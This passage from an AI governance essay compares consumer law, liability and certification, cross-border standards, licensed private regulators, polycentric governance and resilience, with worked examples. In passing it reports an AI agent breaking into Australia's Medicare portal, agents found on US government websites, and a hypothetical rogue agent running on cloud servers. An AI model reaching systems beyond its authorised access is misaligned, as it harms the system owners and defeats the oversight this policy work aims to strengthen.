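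The early DNA rules, another useful precedent, let scientists work with organisms they did not fully understand, provided that the barriers matched the possible danger. A fence is a similar barrier for a robot whose movements nobody can predict. Containment works less well for a humanoid in a home or hospital, where it cannot be fenced off. Regulators could also relax the requirements as evidence accumulates, as the NIH did.

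Grant conditions would have little effect on companies, but they could work well for biological design tools, many of which come from university laboratories that depend on public money.

**Search.** As with CFCs, billions of people depend on a few producers, and a rule for Google changes what nearly all of them see. Every government could agree on how much chlorine was in the atmosphere, and nearly all wanted less of it. But the harm from a search result can't be measured that way, and the Chinese authorities may want to remove a result that European regulators want to protect. Search rules are therefore likely to keep differing between countries, even though the same few companies have to follow them.

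## What can be governed without central control?

Controls on CFCs and nuclear material worked because a few suppliers made something that everyone else needed. Many AI systems don't depend on such a supplier, or stop depending on one once their weights are public. Governments can still act through consumer law, lawsuits, technical standards, private inspectors and better defences. None of these requires a single body that knows about every developer, but each requires something else that may be missing, such as enough time to repair the damage or a company with enough money to pay for it.

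### Laws that already exist

Laws against misleading customers apply to companies that sell AI just as they apply to companies that sell vitamins. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices that is much older than the AI industry. Under the statutory test quoted in *Civil Government Enforcement*, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can enforce this ban against AI companies without defining AI or waiting for Congress to pass a new law.

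According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority*, the FTC has long used its authority over such practices to police privacy and cybersecurity, including in areas where Congress gave it no specific authority. More recently, the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which had exaggerated how well its software could detect AI-written text. In cases like these, the FTC only has to find the company that made the claim, regardless of who trained the model or how many people contributed to the code.

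The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies is far more ambitious. It began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages on 14 October. The FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and privacy policies. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

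Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that Anthropic expects the inquiry might bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. An investigation can therefore influence a company well before any court rules.

The main weakness is that consumer law is meant to protect consumers, who may not be the ones harmed. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the victim was a foreign government that had not bought anything from OpenAI. The FTC might have to address the break-in indirectly, by building a case on what OpenAI had told its customers about its safeguards.

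The FTC's power to penalise companies is also limited. It can ask for injunctions and refunds, but it can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. The Congressional Research Service notes that Facebook's $5 billion penalty was for breaking an order. A company's first offence may therefore lead to little more than an instruction to stop.

Broad powers are also easy to misuse. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to treat AI developers as likely false advertisers if they steer a model's answers towards aims that users do not expect. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no deceived customer. He also argues that choosing what a chatbot says is editing, which the US Constitution protects. One of his examples is a chatbot that openly promotes Catholic views but also promises the truth. This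 is an opinion piece, but the worry is reasonable, because a power vague enough to cover unforeseen harms also lets officials choose targets for political reasons.

### Scherer's liability plan

Lawsuits also work without a list of developers, provided that the victim can find someone to sue. Scherer proposed a law that would make such lawsuits easier. A new agency would test AI systems and certify the safe ones, without banning the rest. If a certified system caused harm, the companies behind it would pay only if the victim proved negligence, meaning that they had failed to take reasonable care. Companies behind an uncertified system would face strict liability and have to pay even if they had been careful. Their liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

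Suppose a supplier updates the AI model that controls a robot arm in a car plant. The arm then swings wider than before and injures a visiting technician, who suffers losses of $1 million. (An employee of the plant would normally claim workers' compensation instead.) The supplier had tested the update with reasonable care, but the fault appears only with this plant's layout. The integrator had carelessly left a gap in the fence.

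If the system is certified, the technician has to prove negligence. The supplier was not negligent, so it pays nothing. The integrator pays if the technician can show that a careful firm would have closed the gap. Without the gap, the technician might get nothing from anyone. Scherer adds a public fund for victims, but it pays only if all the companies involved are insolvent. A technician who won against a bankrupt integrator could go unpaid because the supplier was solvent.

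If the system is uncertified, the technician only has to show that it caused the injury. The easiest target is the model's supplier, which probably has the most money and owes the whole $1 million. The supplier can then sue the others for their shares. If a court puts 50% of the responsibility on the integrator, 30% on the supplier and 20% on the factory owner, the supplier gets $700,000 back. If the integrator is bankrupt, the supplier may recover only $200,000 and lose $800,000.

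The result changes again if the supplier's model was certified but the integrator retrained it on pictures of new parts. The court would first decide when the product stopped matching the certified version. The supplier would keep its protection, while the integrator and the factory owner would face strict liability. This rule suits diffuse development because whoever changes a system takes on the risk, and the agency need not track every change. It may be easier to apply to AI than to other products, since a court can compare two files of weights.

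The plan relies on companies wanting certification. If a system causes harm worth L a year, and victims could prove negligence for a fraction q of it, certification is worth paying for when its yearly cost K is low enough:

K < (1 − q)L

With L at $10 million and q at 0.3, a company would pay up to $7 million a year. But victims would no longer be compensated for that $7 million of harm, so the bargain is good for the public only if the agency's tests prevent enough accidents to make up for it. Applicants would have to give the agency their complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Hadfield doubts that anyone yet has the science to do this well, because researchers cannot reliably predict how a large model will behave.

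Joint liability works well when developers are scattered, because a victim can claim the full amount from a local seller without having to trace an anonymous programmer abroad. Read literally, though, Scherer's rule covers everyone in the chain of development, which might include volunteers who wrote a free code library. A legislature would probably want to exempt them.

Liability is much weaker against very large harms. A company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Certification would also do little to deter a criminal who misuses a free model. Scherer accepts that if AI could cause a catastrophe, governments may need to approve systems before sale, as they do with medicines. He also mentions compulsory insurance, which would at least make more money available for ordinary accidents.

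### Standards that cross borders

A robot maker that sells in forty countries would rather not take a separate safety test for each one. Under a mutual recognition agreement, governments keep their own rules but accept test results from each other's approved laboratories. A laboratory in Japan, for example, can certify some electrical products for sale in the EU. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "regulatory interoperability" for rules designed to overlap, as when several countries write the same technical standard into law. Overlapping rules also give companies less reason to move to the country with the weakest ones.

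Faveri and Marchant have collected more than 1,400 standards that concern AI or related subjects. A report by Faveri and colleagues describes companies that do not know which standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would save money if countries' rules matched. Smaller exporters would also save money, and they can less easily afford lawyers in many countries.

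Standards work best when nearly everyone wants the same result. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of steam boilers, which used to explode on American riverboats. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up standards for their design and maintenance, and there was little public disagreement about the aim. Robot safety is similar, which helps explain why Europe, the United States and China can draw on the same machinery standards. Bias in AI is different. A 2021 international report lists several statistical measures of unfairness, and choosing among them is a political decision that Hadfield and Clark do not think engineers should make.

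Even technical cooperation can fail. Governments began trying to harmonise medical device rules in 1992 and still had no common system twenty years later, partly because they could not coordinate the necessary changes in their laws. Governments can also use recognition as leverage in other negotiations. When talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland collapsed in May 2021, the EU stopped updating their agreement on medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost easy access to the European market.

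### Private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to stop writing detailed technical rules for AI and set the results they want instead, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. The government would then license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved those results. Every car company would have to hire one of them and obey its rules. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but a regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the target.

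A government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. These regulators could also pay for expertise that a public agency cannot afford, and develop tools such as software that finds dangerous driving in a fleet's data. Hadfield and Clark expect them to work across borders too, though each government would still set its own target. One regulator might check the training data for a facial-recognition product while another tests the finished product. If Country A licensed both regulators and Country B only the second, a company that hired the second could sell in both countries.

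The closest existing model is FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, so its record is a poor guide to how the market part of the proposal would work.

Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark themselves point to the credit-rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, and to the poorly funded federal oversight of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield replies that a private regulator caught cheating would lose all its business at once. This threat deters cheating if the government can detect failures in time, as it could with car accidents. But if the requirement is that a model not make a biological attack more likely, there may be no failures to count until an attack happens.

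Competition also takes enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could not support a market in regulators, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. Their proposal fits the thousands of businesses that use hiring software or robots much better. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield was advising OpenAI when they wrote the paper.)

New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Other employers may have decided that the law did not cover their software, since it leaves much of that judgement to them. The city also set no pass mark and did not license the auditors, whereas Hadfield and Clark would do both. So the result is better evidence against loosely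 written audit laws than against regulatory markets.

### Overlapping bodies

Polycentric governance goes further, because nobody is in overall charge. The idea owes much to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed shared resources, such as fisheries and water supplies, for decades and sometimes centuries without government control or private ownership. Many economists had assumed that people would ruin such resources without one or the other.

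In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots, then moved along one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Enforcement took almost no effort, because a fisher who arrived at a good spot would notice immediately if someone else was already there. Near Los Angeles, where heavy pumping was drawing seawater into the groundwater, several bodies managed the basin together and none controlled the others. The users formed an association and negotiated limits, a court made the limits binding, a new public district paid for replacement water, and an official published how much each user pumped.

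*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI. It opposes a single global regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that the UN Secretary-General and Sam Altman have both suggested. It favours a loose network of governments, standards bodies, safety institutes and companies. Some of their work would overlap, but this lets people compare approaches and leaves other bodies in place if one fails. Transluce's discovery of OpenAI's agents on US government websites supports this argument.

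Kerry and colleagues take the internet, which has no central governing body, as their model. They admit that the internet has also spread harmful material and that engineers had to add much of its security later. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a developer can ignore a safety rule and still sell its AI model, while a network has to follow the internet's shared technical rules to connect to the others.

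Ostrom's cases also had advantages that AI mostly lacks. The fishers lost their own catch if their rules failed. They could see one another's boats, whereas outsiders cannot see what a company is training. They also met year after year, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with its developer or the people it harms.

Frontier developers come closer to Ostrom's conditions because they are few and deal with one another constantly, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development. A narrow exemption with a government observer present at the companies' discussions might ease some of this suspicion.

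When regulators' responsibilities overlap, it can also be unclear who should receive a warning, as in the Medicare breach, so a network of regulators still needs a rule about who notifies whom.

### Preparing for misuse

Resilience means limiting the damage when prevention fails. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put it at the centre of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so keeping a capability away from every attacker would require intrusive controls. Such controls would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a failure at one of them would affect everybody.

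They add that a model often has no information about how its output will be used. An advertiser and a scammer can make the same request for a persuasive email. An email provider that sees thousands of copies, or a bank that sees an unusual transfer, has better evidence and can act regardless of which model wrote the message. The short lag between closed and open-weight models strengthens this argument.

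*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea in more detail, distinguishing between avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. For example, if a criminal clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money, phone companies can make it harder to fake her number, and the father's bank can delay the payment. The bank can also refund him afterwards, as British rules have required in many such cases since October 2024. Bernardi and colleagues want these measures used alongside limits on dangerous models.

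Resilience is needed even when prevention is very good. If safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Yet *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds far more work on prevention than on crisis response. As with cutting emissions, each organisation has a reason to leave crisis response to others.

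Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. This could reveal conflicts between the plans before an emergency happens. For example, a cloud company might plan to shut down servers that a rogue AI agent was using, without knowing that a hospital relied on them.

The most serious objection is that some harms spread too fast or do too much damage to repair. If infections with an engineered virus doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, one case would become about a million in 100 days (2²⁰). An international vaccine coalition aims to develop new vaccines within 100 days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months. Mengesha argues that the institutions that handle nuclear accidents and epidemics built up trust over decades and learned from their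 mistakes, but that very severe AI incidents may leave no chance to learn that way.

This objection is much stronger against remedies than against defences. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can store protective equipment and improve ventilation in public buildings, before anyone releases a virus. But these measures take years, and a dangerous model may arrive sooner. Hadfield rejects the view that AI is a normal technology for which ordinary legal methods will be enough. For the few capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, it makes sense to limit access as well, even if the limits only allow time to build better defences.

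### Which approach for which risk?

| Risk | Most suitable approach | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about AI products | Existing consumer law | Whether cases against a few companies deter the rest |
| Robot accidents | Liability and shared standards | Whether certification reduces injuries |
| Unfair decisions by hiring software | Licensed private regulators | Whether competition makes inspections better or laxer |
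| Faults and incidents that cross borders | Overlapping bodies with a duty to share reports | Whether they find more than one central body would |
| Scams and routine cyberattacks | Resilience | How much each defence reduces losses |
| Engineered pandemics | Limits on access, with defences built in advance | Whether either would work in a real attack |

The evidence is thin in every row. The FTC's inquiry has not yet produced a public ruling, and nobody has tried Scherer's plan or a full regulatory market. Comparing state laws will not isolate the effect of audits either. Illinois will require audits and California does not, but the same companies operate in both states, so an audit in Illinois would also affect their behaviour in California.

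Accidents are the easiest risk to study. A government could introduce certification for factory robots in some regions before others and compare the injury rates. If uncertified robots injured one person a year per thousand machines, and certification prevented a fifth of those injuries, researchers would need about 350,000 robots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. China installs about that many robots a year. Engineered pandemics have no injury rate to compare, so governments would have to rely on drills and tests of individual defences, such as sending fake orders for dangerous DNA to see which companies fill them.
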